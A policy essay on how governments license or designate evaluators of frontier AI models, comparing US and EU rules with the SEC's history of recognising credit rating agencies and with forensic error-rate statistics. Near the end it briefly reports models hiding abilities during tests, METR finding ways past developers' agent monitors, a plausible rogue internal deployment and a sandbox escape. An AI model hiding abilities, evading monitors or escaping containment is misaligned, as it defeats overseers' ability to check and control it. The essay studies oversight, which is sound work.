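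The compliance auditor needs no licence. It must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accountancy firm that had retained a few former AI researchers would have this experience, and a start-up that had been paying such people for six months might too, without either having shown that it could find problems at an AI company.

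An IVO would need a licence from a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it, and the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had shown it was independent from the AI industry, and that every element of the plan was adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models it assessed. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on licences, much as in Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

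These conditions do not include past evaluations, but the finding of adequacy may be too demanding for any evaluator, new or old. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To judge that, an evaluator would have to estimate economic and scientific benefits as well as the chance of a disaster, and few red teams know how to do both. To "ensure" acceptable mitigation is also a lot to ask of a field whose methods are still changing, and of an assessor that can only recommend fixes.

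An Under Secretary who applied the words strictly might license nobody. The duty to hire an IVO would then never begin, because the deadline falls a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with capacity to take on a client, or later for companies that reach the threshold afterwards. The sponsors presumably had the sensible aim of protecting developers from a shortage of evaluators, but under this rule a very high standard for evaluators would produce less oversight than a moderate one.

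The FRONTIER Act's independence test is broader than California's, which concerns the applicant's relationship with the particular company it assesses. The Act would require independence from the whole industry, and its rules would include self-audits of the independence of the applicant's staff and leadership. Accenture, with 30,000 professionals due for training on Claude, might be able to assess one of Anthropic's competitors as a California IVO and still be refused a federal licence. Apollo could face a similar problem because it sells monitoring tools to AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies, so a strict rule on past employment would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best.

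Once an IVO has a licence, keeping it depends partly on its results. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO's plan was materially misleading, if the IVO seriously departed from the plan or lost its independence, or if technology made its methods obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified fell short of the acceptable level. In that case, the IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the relevant failure and recommended adequate corrections, and that the models fell short because the developer did not make them.

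This comes closer than anything else in these texts to judging evaluators by whether they were right. But it gives an IVO that fears losing its licence a reason to list every conceivable weakness, so that whatever goes wrong is already in the report. The Under Secretary would need to look at how well the IVO separated serious problems from trivial ones, or the reports could become long and useless.

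Under the bill, a licensed IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who do not appear to need a separate licence. The specialists must meet the same obligations for their part of the work, and the IVO remains responsible for the whole assessment. A three-person group with deep knowledge of one risk could start as a subcontractor, provided someone records which findings were its own. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that congressional auditors would report every year on the IVO market and the independence of the firms in it.

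On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the July text. The full revised text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning third-party audits, and Trahan's earlier summary named the Illinois law as one of its targets. Under the revision, state laws that are more protective would survive. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision still relies on IVOs and that Obernolte has not formally joined it.

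Of two rival proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs, while the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have given CAISI the main licensing role and shielded IVOs from most lawsuits. CAISI does this kind of testing itself, so it would be better able than a new office to notice a weak application.

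### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats evaluators much as older product-safety laws do. National authorities designate them as "notified bodies" under conditions set in Article 31. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses and of that company's competitors, and it may not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It needs quality management, cybersecurity and, unless the state takes on the liability, insurance. Its staff must have experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, but a new firm can meet this requirement by hiring experienced people.

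An applicant without an accreditation certificate may instead submit documents that prove the same things, which helps newcomers. The European Commission and the other member states then have two months to object, rather than the two weeks they have for an accredited body. When the evidence is weaker, a longer check seems better than a refusal.

Incumbents still have an advantage. Bodies that already check products such as medical devices can assess the AI in those products once authorities have checked them against the main parts of Article 31. For most other high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the company assesses its own system. The main exception is biometrics, where a company needs a notified body if it has not applied the official technical standards in full. Designation has also been slow. The rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but BSI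 was still seeking the status in October 2026.

Frontier models fall under a different part of the Act, which the EU supplemented in July 2025 with a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the Code use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those with the most capable models agree, with some exceptions, to have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test those models. The Code's criteria for evaluators are expertise in the particular risk and experience evaluating models. None of the American texts comes as close to requiring experience of the work itself, though a new firm made up of former METR staff could presumably meet these criteria.

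The Code contains no register or licence for evaluators. The developer decides who is qualified, and the Commission can question the decision afterwards. A developer that searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. The more experience a developer requires, the more likely it is to find no qualified evaluator and be allowed to go ahead without one.

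### The answers side by side

| Text | Who recognises, and in what form | What the evaluator must show | Is past work required? | Must companies use a recognised body? | Status and start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency; designation | Risk-assessment ability, expert staff, managed conflicts, independence | Not expressly; "demonstrated expertise" is open to interpretation | No | Enacted; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
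| California AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency; registration | In the 2025 version, identity, services and operating procedure | No, in the 2025 version | Auditors must register; the law orders no audits | Enacted; registration by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection; designation of up to five | Expert leadership | None reported | No | Enacted May 2026; pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Competence and financial independence | None reported | An audit is mandatory, but no official recognition exists | Enacted; audits from 2028 |
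| Ohio HB 628 | Attorney general; voluntary "licence" | Independence from the industry, rigorous methods | None reported | No | Introduced December 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Nobody | "Demonstrated competence", no financial ties | Experience of employing or contracting with experts | An audit is mandatory for large developers, with no licence needed | Bill; one year after enactment |
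| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Commerce Department; licence | Adequate plan, qualified staff, independence from the industry | No | Yes, for very large developers | Bill; one year after the first suitable licence |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | National authorities; designation | Independence, resources, insurance, experienced staff | Of the staff, not the firm | For some high-risk systems | In force; rules for notified bodies since August 2025 |
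| EU Code of Practice | Nobody; the developer chooses | Independence, expertise in the risk, information security | Experience of evaluating models | Signatories need an external evaluator, with exceptions | Published July 2025; voluntary |

The FRONTIER rows follow the July text.

### Where experience comes in

Experience appears in three places in the table, and in each a new firm could probably meet the requirement by hiring the right people. That is reasonable in a young field where only a few hundred people have the relevant skill and they change employers often. But a track record also gives a firm a reputation to lose if it approves a bad model, and a new firm has none. Fee rules, conflict-of-interest rules and the power to revoke a licence have to give it a reason to be careful instead, and only the FRONTIER Act ties revocation directly to evaluations that turn out to be wrong.

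Under SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, officials would judge an applicant's competence almost entirely from written descriptions of its methods and staff. Neither text requires them to watch the applicant work or give it a problem with a known answer, though both allow it. California could add a trial assessment to its application without changing the law, and the agency has a year to decide.

The American laws enacted so far fit together badly. One state will require audits but has nobody to recognise auditors, while California will recognise evaluators but does not require audits. The first auditors will be appointed before either state is ready, because the companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. Those auditors will have a year of experience to cite when California starts taking applications, and they will have got some of that experience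 because a developer liked the terms.

This matters most in Illinois, where a developer's general counsel will have to choose an auditor in 2027 and be ready to defend the choice to a state official or a jury. "Competent" has no official definition, so a well-known firm will be the easiest choice to defend.

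## Market standing as a test: the case of credit rating agencies

A lawyer who defends an auditor by saying that the firm is well known is appealing to its market standing, meaning how widely its customers and the users of its reports already accept it. An official can easily check an evaluator's standing by counting its clients, without reading any of its reports. Competence, the ability to do the work properly, is much harder to judge from outside. A track record takes effort to examine, but it provides some evidence of competence.

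Competence, a track record and market standing don't always go together. If a few METR staff started a firm, it would probably be competent but have no clients or reports. A university group may have published several careful evaluations that no company has heard of. Accenture has about 9,000 clients but is new to evaluating models from inside a developer.

A firm's market standing is reasonable evidence of competence when its customers can tell good work from bad and lose something if they choose badly. US securities regulators relied on market standing for three decades to decide which agencies' credit ratings would have legal effect, and the results are unusually well documented.

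### Staff letters and the test of acceptance

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Bonds above a certain grade count as "investment grade", and American regulators have long used that cutoff. According to Carrier Management (2013), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency banned banks from holding bonds below it in 1936. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings in 1975, in a rule on how much capital brokers must hold. The rule required brokers to deduct a percentage, known as a haircut, from the value of the securities they owned in case prices fell. The SEC set smaller haircuts for investment-grade bonds because these were usually easier to sell and steadier in price.

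The SEC also had to limit whose ratings counted, or brokers could have used a generous rating from anyone. It accepted ratings from any "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO) but did not define the term. Thirty years later, the SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005) proposed a definition and described how its staff had decided which agencies qualified without one.

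An agency that wanted the status asked the staff for a "no-action letter", a statement that they would not recommend enforcement against brokers who treated the agency's ratings as those of an NRSRO. Before writing one, they looked at the agency's finances, the size and quality of its staff, its independence from the companies it rated, its procedures and its handling of confidential information. They gave most weight to whether the "predominant users of securities ratings" in the United States recognised the agency as a source of credible and reliable ratings. In 1975 they accepted Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, the "big three", because people across the country already used their ratings.

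Relying on market acceptance was sensible in 1975. The SEC did not have to judge anyone's methods, and the users were mostly investors, who were on the opposite side of the deal from the rated companies and lost money when a highly rated borrower failed to repay. Their acceptance of the ratings also owed little to the SEC, which had not yet used ratings in its rules.

### The circle

That last condition stopped holding as soon as the rule took effect. Suppose a new agency produced better ratings than Moody's but had no letter. A broker who bought a bond with only the new agency's rating would not get the smaller haircut. Companies issuing bonds would have little reason to pay for that rating, so investors would rarely come across it. Without investors who used its ratings, the agency could not get a letter.

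The circularity mattered more as other rules adopted the term, because each new use made recognition more valuable while the test for getting it stayed the same. The SEC used the term to limit what money market funds could buy. Congress used it in 1984 to define which mortgage securities qualified for favourable treatment, and the Department of Education used it to assess colleges' finances.

The staff recognised four more agencies between 1982 and 1991, all of which later merged with or sold themselves to other recognised agencies. The staff then recognised no others until February 2003, although several American and foreign agencies had asked for recognition by 1994. The SEC asked for comments on the problem that year and proposed formal criteria in 1997, but never adopted them. When it asked again in 2003, most of the 46 people and organisations who replied wanted to keep the existing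 system. LACE Financial, a small rating agency, was among the few who objected that the system's criteria kept newcomers out.

*An Economic Analysis of the SEC's Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, estimated what the NRSRO standard was worth to the incumbents. S&P and Moody's together held about 80% of the ratings market. From 2000 to 2004 they earned average annual returns on assets of 39% and 37%, against less than 10% for firms in competitive industries. The gap probably overstates the effect of the SEC's rule, because rating agencies own few physical assets and would show high returns on assets anyway. The incumbents also benefit from investors' preference for familiar scales that let them compare bonds. But returns that high for so long are hard to explain without some barrier to entry.

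Meanwhile the SEC had little idea how well the recognised agencies worked, even though its staff had given them legal privileges. The SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003) noted that they had rated the energy company Enron a good credit risk until four days before it declared bankruptcy. Senate staff who investigated found that the agencies had shown a disappointing lack of diligence. When the SEC examined the agencies in 2002, it had no record-keeping rules designed for them, and they claimed that the First Amendment allowed them to withhold some documents.

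### The 2006 reform

In 2006 Congress replaced the letters with registration. The law (OpenJurist, *15 USC 78o7*) requires applicants to submit their methods, their conflicts of interest and statistics on how their past ratings performed. The SEC has 90 days to register an applicant or begin proceedings to refuse it. It can refuse an agency that lacks the money or management to produce ratings with integrity.

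A narrower form of the acceptance test remains. An applicant needs written certifications from at least ten large, unaffiliated institutional investors stating that they have used its ratings for at least the previous three years. The applicant registers for particular classes of ratings, such as those for insurers or government securities, and needs at least two certifications for each class.

It is far easier for an agency to find ten investors who use its ratings than to show a national consensus. It can also complete its three years of use without official status if investors value its opinion enough to pay for it. Egan-Jones, which is paid mainly by investors, had operated since 1995 when it registered in December 2007. But a new agency has to survive for three years while its ratings have no legal value, which is difficult if it expects bond issuers to pay.

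The investors have to certify only that they used the ratings, not that the ratings were right. The SEC may not make that judgement either, because the law bars it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. SEC staff (2025) therefore warn that registration is not a "seal of approval" and that users must judge the quality of ratings themselves. The performance statistics help with this, but a new agency's statistics will cover few defaults.

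Congress exempted from the certifications any agency that had received a staff letter before 2 August 2006. Five active agencies benefited: S&P, Moody's, Fitch, the Canadian agency DBRS and the insurance specialist A.M. Best. The exemption probably made little practical difference, because S&P could easily have found ten users, but it looks unfair that firms that had gained from the old test never had to pass the new one. The SEC (2007) wanted to avoid a period with no NRSROs, when dozens of rules would have stopped working.

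In one case the SEC accepted a parent company's record in place of an agency's own. Morningstar Credit Ratings, already registered for asset-backed securities, wanted to add financial institutions and companies in 2016. Its parent had rated both for more than five years, and the parent's rating group was about to move to the subsidiary, where it would keep substantially similar methods and models. The SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Exemption of Morningstar Credit Ratings, LLC* (2016) accepted certifications about the parent's ratings, but Morningstar had to file certifications about its own ratings three to four years later. Regulators of AI evaluators will face similar requests when teams leave one organisation to found another, and asking whether the same people will use the same methods seems a good way to decide them.

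### Who got in

The number of recognised agencies grew after the reform, though slowly:

| Date | Recognised agencies | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3 | The staff accept S&P, Moody's and Fitch |
| January 2003 | 3 | Four agencies recognised from 1982 to 1991 have disappeared into others |
| April 2005 | 5 | DBRS and A.M. Best receive letters |
| September 2007 | 7 | The first registrations under the new law |
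| June 2008 | 10 | Egan-Jones, LACE Financial and Realpoint register |
| December 2024 | 10 | Two agencies have withdrawn; HR Ratings of Mexico and Demotech have joined |
| January 2026 | 11 | Pacific Credit Rating registers |

The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* shows only three first-time registrations since the middle of 2008, and nobody applied in 2024. One of the three, Pacific Credit Rating, had already been issuing ratings for 30 years when it registered, having started in 1995, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Registration of Clasificadora de Riesgo Pacific Credit Rating S.A.C* (2026).

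The big three's share of all ratings fell only slightly, from 98.8% at the end of 2007 to 96.5% at the end of 2012, according to SEC figures in Carrier Management. A financial crisis occurred between those dates, and a federal commission partly blamed the three agencies for it because they had given top grades to risky mortgage bonds. More recently, S&P had 50% of 2.11 million ratings and Moody's had 31.7%, according to SEC figures that Egan-Jones (2026) quoted in March. Their combined share of about 82% is close to the Mercatus estimate from before the reform, though the two sources may have measured it differently.

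Some of this stability comes from counting every rating still in force, including those on bonds that companies and towns issued decades ago. Newcomers do better among new deals. Kroll Bond Rating Agency led the market for rating mortgage-backed securities in 2025 (Bancroft, 2026, *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS*), though Fitch had overtaken it by the second quarter of 2026 (Bancroft, 2026, *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q*). Kroll holds the registration that the SEC granted in 2008 to LACE Financial, the small agency that had complained about the barriers in 2003. Under the old test, Kroll might never have been able to compete.

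Buyers can keep excluding new rating agencies after the law has made it easier for them to enter the market. According to an opinion piece in Open Banker, CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, accepts only the big three in several of its investment programmes, and similar restrictions at other state pension funds affect more than $1 trillion in assets. A fund manager has little to gain from trusting an unfamiliar agency and would have to explain the choice if a bond it had rated failed.

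Small agencies also find some of the SEC's other rules harder to meet. An NRSRO may not issue a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of the NRSRO's revenue in the previous financial year. In March 2026 the SEC refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption from this rule after a client ordered an unexpectedly large number of ratings. Egan-Jones (2026) objected that small firms naturally depend more on each client and put its own market share at 0.67% by value.

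The same rule would be nearly impossible to apply to frontier AI. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from the six companies that signed the White House accord would get about 17% from each.

The SEC has also been strict about resources. In March it questioned whether Egan-Jones had enough money and management to rate government debt and asset-backed securities, two classes the firm had been banned from rating more than a decade earlier (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt*, 2026). In August it declined the application, though Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to address any concerns. Almost 19 years after registering, the firm is still asking for permission to expand, which suggests that certifications from investors count for less with the SEC than they did in 2007.

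### Entry can lower quality

Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) is the best-known evidence against assuming from this history that the SEC should have let more agencies in sooner. They studied the period in which Fitch grew from a distant third into a serious rival to S&P and Moody's. Fitch gained more ground in some industries than in others, so they could compare how ratings changed where it was strong and where it was weak.

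As Fitch's market share grew, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings. Their ratings also corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. One likely reason is that bond issuers choose and pay their raters, so an extra agency makes it easier to find a generous one. Another is that competition cuts the future profits a good reputation would bring, so agencies have less reason to protect theirs.

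The study has limits as a guide to recognition. Fitch had held the status since 1975, so the study covers the growth of a known firm, and the ratings that got worse were its competitors'. Fitch may also have grown fastest in industries where ratings were becoming harder to get right for other reasons. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that competition alone will raise standards when the assessed company picks its assessor.

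More recent evidence on the newer agencies comes from private ratings, which an agency shows only to the borrower or selected investors. Insurers increasingly buy debt with these ratings and use them to work out how much capital they must hold. SEC staff observed that Egan-Jones and Kroll, which both gained their status after the reform, issue most of them. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of American state insurance regulators, compared private ratings with scores from its own valuation office. It found that the smaller agencies' ratings were notably higher on average, according to a press report that a rival agency filed with ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

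Kroll called the research "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch, which had publicised it, of trying to win market share. The valuation office's scores are also opinions, so the comparison shows disagreement but not who was wrong. Only defaults will show that, and private debt of this kind may take years to mature. But outsiders would find leniency hardest to notice in private ratings, and most evaluations of frontier models are confidential too.

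### Whose acceptance would count in AI

If a regulator applied the SEC's old test to AI evaluators, it would first have to identify the predominant users of their work. For credit ratings these were investors, but for evaluations of frontier models they are mostly the developers, who commission the work, see the full results and decide whether to act on them. Relying on their acceptance would be like asking bond issuers which rating agencies were credible.

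A developer's choice of evaluator is still some evidence of competence, but an evaluator could also lose a client by writing an accurate report that the developer disliked. It would then lose standing with an official who counted clients without knowing why they had left. Since there are only a handful of frontier developers, losing two this way could put a small firm out of business.

Businesses that buy AI systems are more independent of the developer, but they struggle to judge evaluators. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, said that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". By Fathom's account, a Fortune 100 company looking for an evaluator typically calls one of a handful of recognised names. Fathom promotes government licensing and Brown sells assurance, so both would gain from formal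 recognition. Still, one would expect buyers to behave this way in a field without agreed standards. A regulator would learn little from their choices beyond which evaluators are well known, and it could learn that from press coverage.

Businesses also have little direct stake in whether evaluators can test for the most serious risks. A bank will soon notice if a model handles its customers' complaints badly, and may drop the evaluator that recommended it, but the bank loses nothing directly if the model gives a stranger useful advice about a pathogen. A certification rule like the one for rating agencies, in which ten business users vouch for an evaluator, might therefore suit a firm such as Vals AI, which measures how well models do professional work. The rule would do little to help a regulator find evaluators that can test for biological misuse, and SecureBio, which does such testing,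 might not qualify under it.

Users also need to be able to read an evaluator's work to judge it. In 2005 the SEC proposed to recognise only agencies that published their ratings free of charge, partly so that the market could judge whether the ratings were credible. Anyone can compare a published rating with what later happened to the bond. Outsiders cannot check a confidential AI evaluation in this way, and even a published report often leaves out how the evaluator tested the model.

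The best sources of references would be government testing teams, which can check an evaluator's findings against their own, and perhaps insurers. An insurer that covered an AI developer would lose money if it relied on a careless report. A regulator could reasonably accept a reference from either, but there are too few of them to make references a requirement. An evaluator that had never worked with a government team would face the same circular requirement that new rating agencies faced in the 1990s.

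### Accenture and the specialists

The choice between an established firm and a specialist already arises in practice. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would work inside Anthropic to test and red-team models, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises that the evaluators will be able to observe models during training and talk directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That is about $200 million a year each, nearly three times the total commitments that METR announced in August.

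Accenture's size is an advantage. It reports about 799,000 employees and about $70 billion in annual revenue, so it can staff several projects at once, pay for security and insurance, and survive the loss of a client. If Anthropic paid it $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue, so in principle it could risk the contract by delivering bad news. It also has a lot to lose from a scandal, since thousands of other clients might leave. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which laboratory tests can miss.

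Large firms are also the only ones that could meet demand quickly. The White House accord and the Illinois law will probably create more work than METR and its peers can staff. If regulators recognised only specialists, companies might wait months for an evaluator or get a rushed evaluation. Much of the Illinois work will be compliance auditing, which large professional firms have long done in other industries.

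Most of Accenture's standing comes from consulting, so it is weak evidence that the firm can detect a model hiding its abilities during a test. The relevant experience is Faculty's. Accenture describes Faculty as a recognised expert that has tested models for some of the leading AI labs, which is a better credential than Accenture's 9,000 clients. But those labs are the companies being assessed, and Accenture's announcement gave no examples of what Faculty had found or missed. In the Morningstar case, the SEC could point to identifiable ratings by an identifiable team. An AI regulator should ask Faculty for the same kind of evidence and give its parent company's name very little weight.

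Accenture's independence is also open to question. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions were that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture's wider commercial partnership with Anthropic seems to conflict with the second condition. The 0.3% calculation therefore understates what Accenture could lose by annoying Anthropic.

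The specialists have critics too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR would meet the letter's condition on payment, but the minimum conditions do not cover such personal ties. Anthropic and METR are discussing having METR join parts of the embedded work using its own funding. Anthropic says that in the long term, funding should come from pooled or government sources. A mixed team might be better than either group alone, if METR could publish its own conclusions.

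Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. The history of the rating agencies shows how that could happen without anyone planning it. The SEC's staff accepted S&P, Moody's and Fitch in 1975 because the market already used them. Other rules came to depend on the list, and in 2006 Congress exempted the same three firms from its new entry test. The first auditors hired under the White House accord will have a plausible case for similar treatment when California writes its criteria. The rating agencies, however, had at least been rating bonds for decades, for investors who could lose money on a bad rating.

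## What a track record can and cannot show

Regulators could check the rating agencies' decades of work by looking at whether highly rated bonds paid their investors back. Some AI evaluators have a few years of experience, and a software trade group has criticised California for not requiring such experience of the evaluators it designates. Whether a regulator should require it depends on how well past work separates good evaluators from bad ones.

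Past work is a track record only if other people can judge its quality. They need to know what the evaluator set out to do, since "tested for biological risk" could describe an afternoon of questions or a study lasting months. They also need results they can check, for instance by repeating a test. The best evidence comes from later events that confirm or contradict the evaluator's findings. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits that clearly violated the standard.

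A finding that something is wrong is much easier to check than a finding that all is well. When METR's staff found ways past the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents, the companies' engineers could repeat the attacks to check whether they worked. If METR had found nothing, outsiders could not have told whether the systems were sound or the attackers were weak. A few flaws that others can reproduce are therefore better evidence of an evaluator's skill than many clean reports, though an evaluator that has mostly examined well-built systems will have fewer flaws to show.

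METR's best-known measurement, a model's "time horizon," is a result that outsiders can check. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and the analysis code, and Gus Hamilton has used the data to try a different statistical model.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 2023 to early 2025. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background, which includes previous evaluations. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 0.15 for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid. A regulator could seldom have told from these reports whether the evaluators had done similar work elsewhere.

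### Firms, people and methods

A track record can belong to a firm, its staff or the method they use. A firm's record shows how it runs its business, including whether it protects secrets and publishes unwelcome findings, and gives the firm a reputation to lose. A person's record is evidence of skills such as getting a model to perform at its best. A method's record shows whether a test detects what it is supposed to detect, regardless of who runs it.

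Most methods of auditing AI have little track record themselves. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents about audits that look at how AI systems interact with other components and their surroundings. About two-thirds proposed an audit approach instead of applying an existing one, for a total of more than 28 different approaches. The searches ended in late 2024, so some of those methods may have seen more use since.

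If five METR researchers left to start a firm next month, the firm would have no track record, but it would have its founders' skills and could use whatever METR has published. About 85% of the tasks behind METR's time horizon estimates are private, so the firm would have to build its own. It would also lack METR's security systems, the colleagues who used to catch the founders' mistakes, and the money to turn down a difficult client.

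A regulator could reasonably count the founders' past work as evidence that the firm can test models, much as the SEC did with Morningstar, but not as evidence that it is secure and independent. The regulator would still have to establish what each founder did, which could be difficult because METR's reports carry METR's name and confidentiality agreements may stop the founders from describing their contributions.

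An established firm whose best people have left raises the opposite problem, because its list of past reports hasn't changed and buyers may not notice that its staff has. Short and colleagues interviewed managers at companies that hire factory auditors and found that the managers chose the auditing firm carefully, then mostly let it decide whom to send. The auditing firms assigned people largely by availability and language. A regulator that relies on a firm's record should at least ask whether the people who did the past work will do the next job.

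### The argument for requiring a record

The Business Software Alliance argued for stricter entry rules in a letter opposing SB 813, two weeks before California's governor signed the bill. BSA (2026) objected that applicants did not have to show minimum experience with AI assessments, a record of successful comparable engagements, accreditation, or independently validated methods. The enacted law leaves all four to the agency's discretion.

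BSA starts from the premise that state approval can make an evaluator seem credible to customers, courts and the public. That seems right, since few buyers will read the agency's criteria, and a jury would probably be impressed to hear that a state-designated organisation had audited a model.

BSA concludes from this that California should not designate anyone unless it can ensure that the title reflects rigorous, objective and consistently applied qualifications. Most recognition schemes could not ensure that. Without a list, buyers would call one of the few evaluators they already know, as Fathom says they do now, and even an imperfect list could be better than that. But a bad evaluator would be more dangerous with the state's approval, so BSA is right to want some minimum of quality.

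Using a track record to ensure minimum quality assumes that past engagements show who is competent. BSA's letter does not defend this assumption or specify who would decide whether an engagement was "successful". If the client decides, a developer could vouch for an evaluator because it liked a lenient report.

Comparable engagements would also be hard to find. BSA says in its letter that methods differ with the type of system, the risk, the context and the purpose of the assessment, and that practices have not yet matured. If so, few past jobs will resemble the next one, and officials will have no agreed way to grade them. BSA can hold both views consistently, since it would rather have no state designation for now. But if California is going to designate evaluators anyway, it has reason to put less weight on their records because the field is immature.

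BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, whose systems evaluators might assess, and the accountancy firm EY, which would probably benefit from a minimum-experience rule. Those interests don't make the argument wrong. BSA's demand for independently validated methods is the strongest of its four, and the history of forensic science supports it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an evaluator has completed 59 assessments, all correctly. If its true error rate were 5%, the chance of such a record would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%, and a higher error rate would make it even less likely. So one can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%, but the record doesn't support a lower figure at that confidence.

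Quality Digest, a trade publication, gives the general formula manufacturers use to decide how many samples to test: n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). Here n is the number of samples that must be tested without a failure, C is the desired confidence, and R is the reliability, meaning the share of cases that come out right. With C and R both at 95%, n is 58.4, which rounds up to 59. Raising R to 99% increases the number of samples to 299.

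| Past assessments, all of them right | Highest error rate one cannot rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

An evaluator that finished ten assessments a year would need about six years to reach the 5% bound and 30 years to reach 1%. A single mistake among the 59 assessments would raise the bound to nearly 8%. A 5% error rate might be tolerable for a test of how well a chatbot summarises documents, but it is far too high for a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

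The calculation also assumes that somebody knows whether each assessment was right. A review of forensic science for President Obama by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) described how this assumption can fail. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified that the unit's error rate was one in 11 million, because the FBI knew of only one mistake among 11 million identifications. The witness had assumed that every mistake had come to light. When researchers tested examiners on fingerprints whose source the researchers knew, the results suggested that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306 in an FBI study and 1 in 18 in a study by another laboratory.

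Examiners had used fingerprints for more than a century without measuring how often they were wrong. PCAST concluded that researchers cannot infer error rates from casework and have to measure them on samples with known answers. It also concluded that experience, accreditation and codes of ethics are no substitute for these measurements. Bitemark examiners, for example, could not consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite, so their years of practice are very weak evidence that their judgments are accurate.

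The 59 assessments also have to be independent of one another. If an evaluator runs the same test on six versions of one model, a blind spot in the test could spoil all six results, so together they may provide little more evidence than one.

A track record also shows little about whether an evaluator can find dangers when those dangers are rare. Suppose that one model in 50 hides a serious danger. An evaluator that passed every model without testing any would have about an 82% chance of being right ten times in a row, and a 30% chance of being right 59 times in a row. After such a streak, its record would look exactly like a careful evaluator's. An official who wants to know whether an evaluator can find dangers should therefore count only the models that had one, and there may be no such models in the record.

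Vague reports should not count as successes either. PCAST gives the extreme example of a method that, in 1,000 tests, produced 990 inconclusive results, 10 false matches and no correct answers. Its error rate is 100% when only conclusive results are counted, and those are the only results courts hear about. An AI evaluator that hedges everything it writes deserves little credit for seldom being wrong.

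### Why AI makes this harder

Leading evaluators do few assessments. METR warns that its limited capacity may lead it to measure some models late and skip others entirely. Its Frontier Risk Report covered four companies' internal models and probably demanded more skill than 50 runs of a standard benchmark, but it counts as only one assessment, or four at most, in the arithmetic above.

Later events rarely settle whether an evaluator was right. If an evaluator warns that a model could help someone make a toxin and the developer fixes the problem before release, nobody will find out whether the danger was real. If the developer ignores the warning, probably nothing will happen, because very few users want to make toxins. METR's conclusion that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment has the same problem, since a year without one would not refute it. Incidents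 such as the July escape from OpenAI's sandbox are exceptions because they let outsiders go back to earlier evaluations and look for what the evaluators missed.

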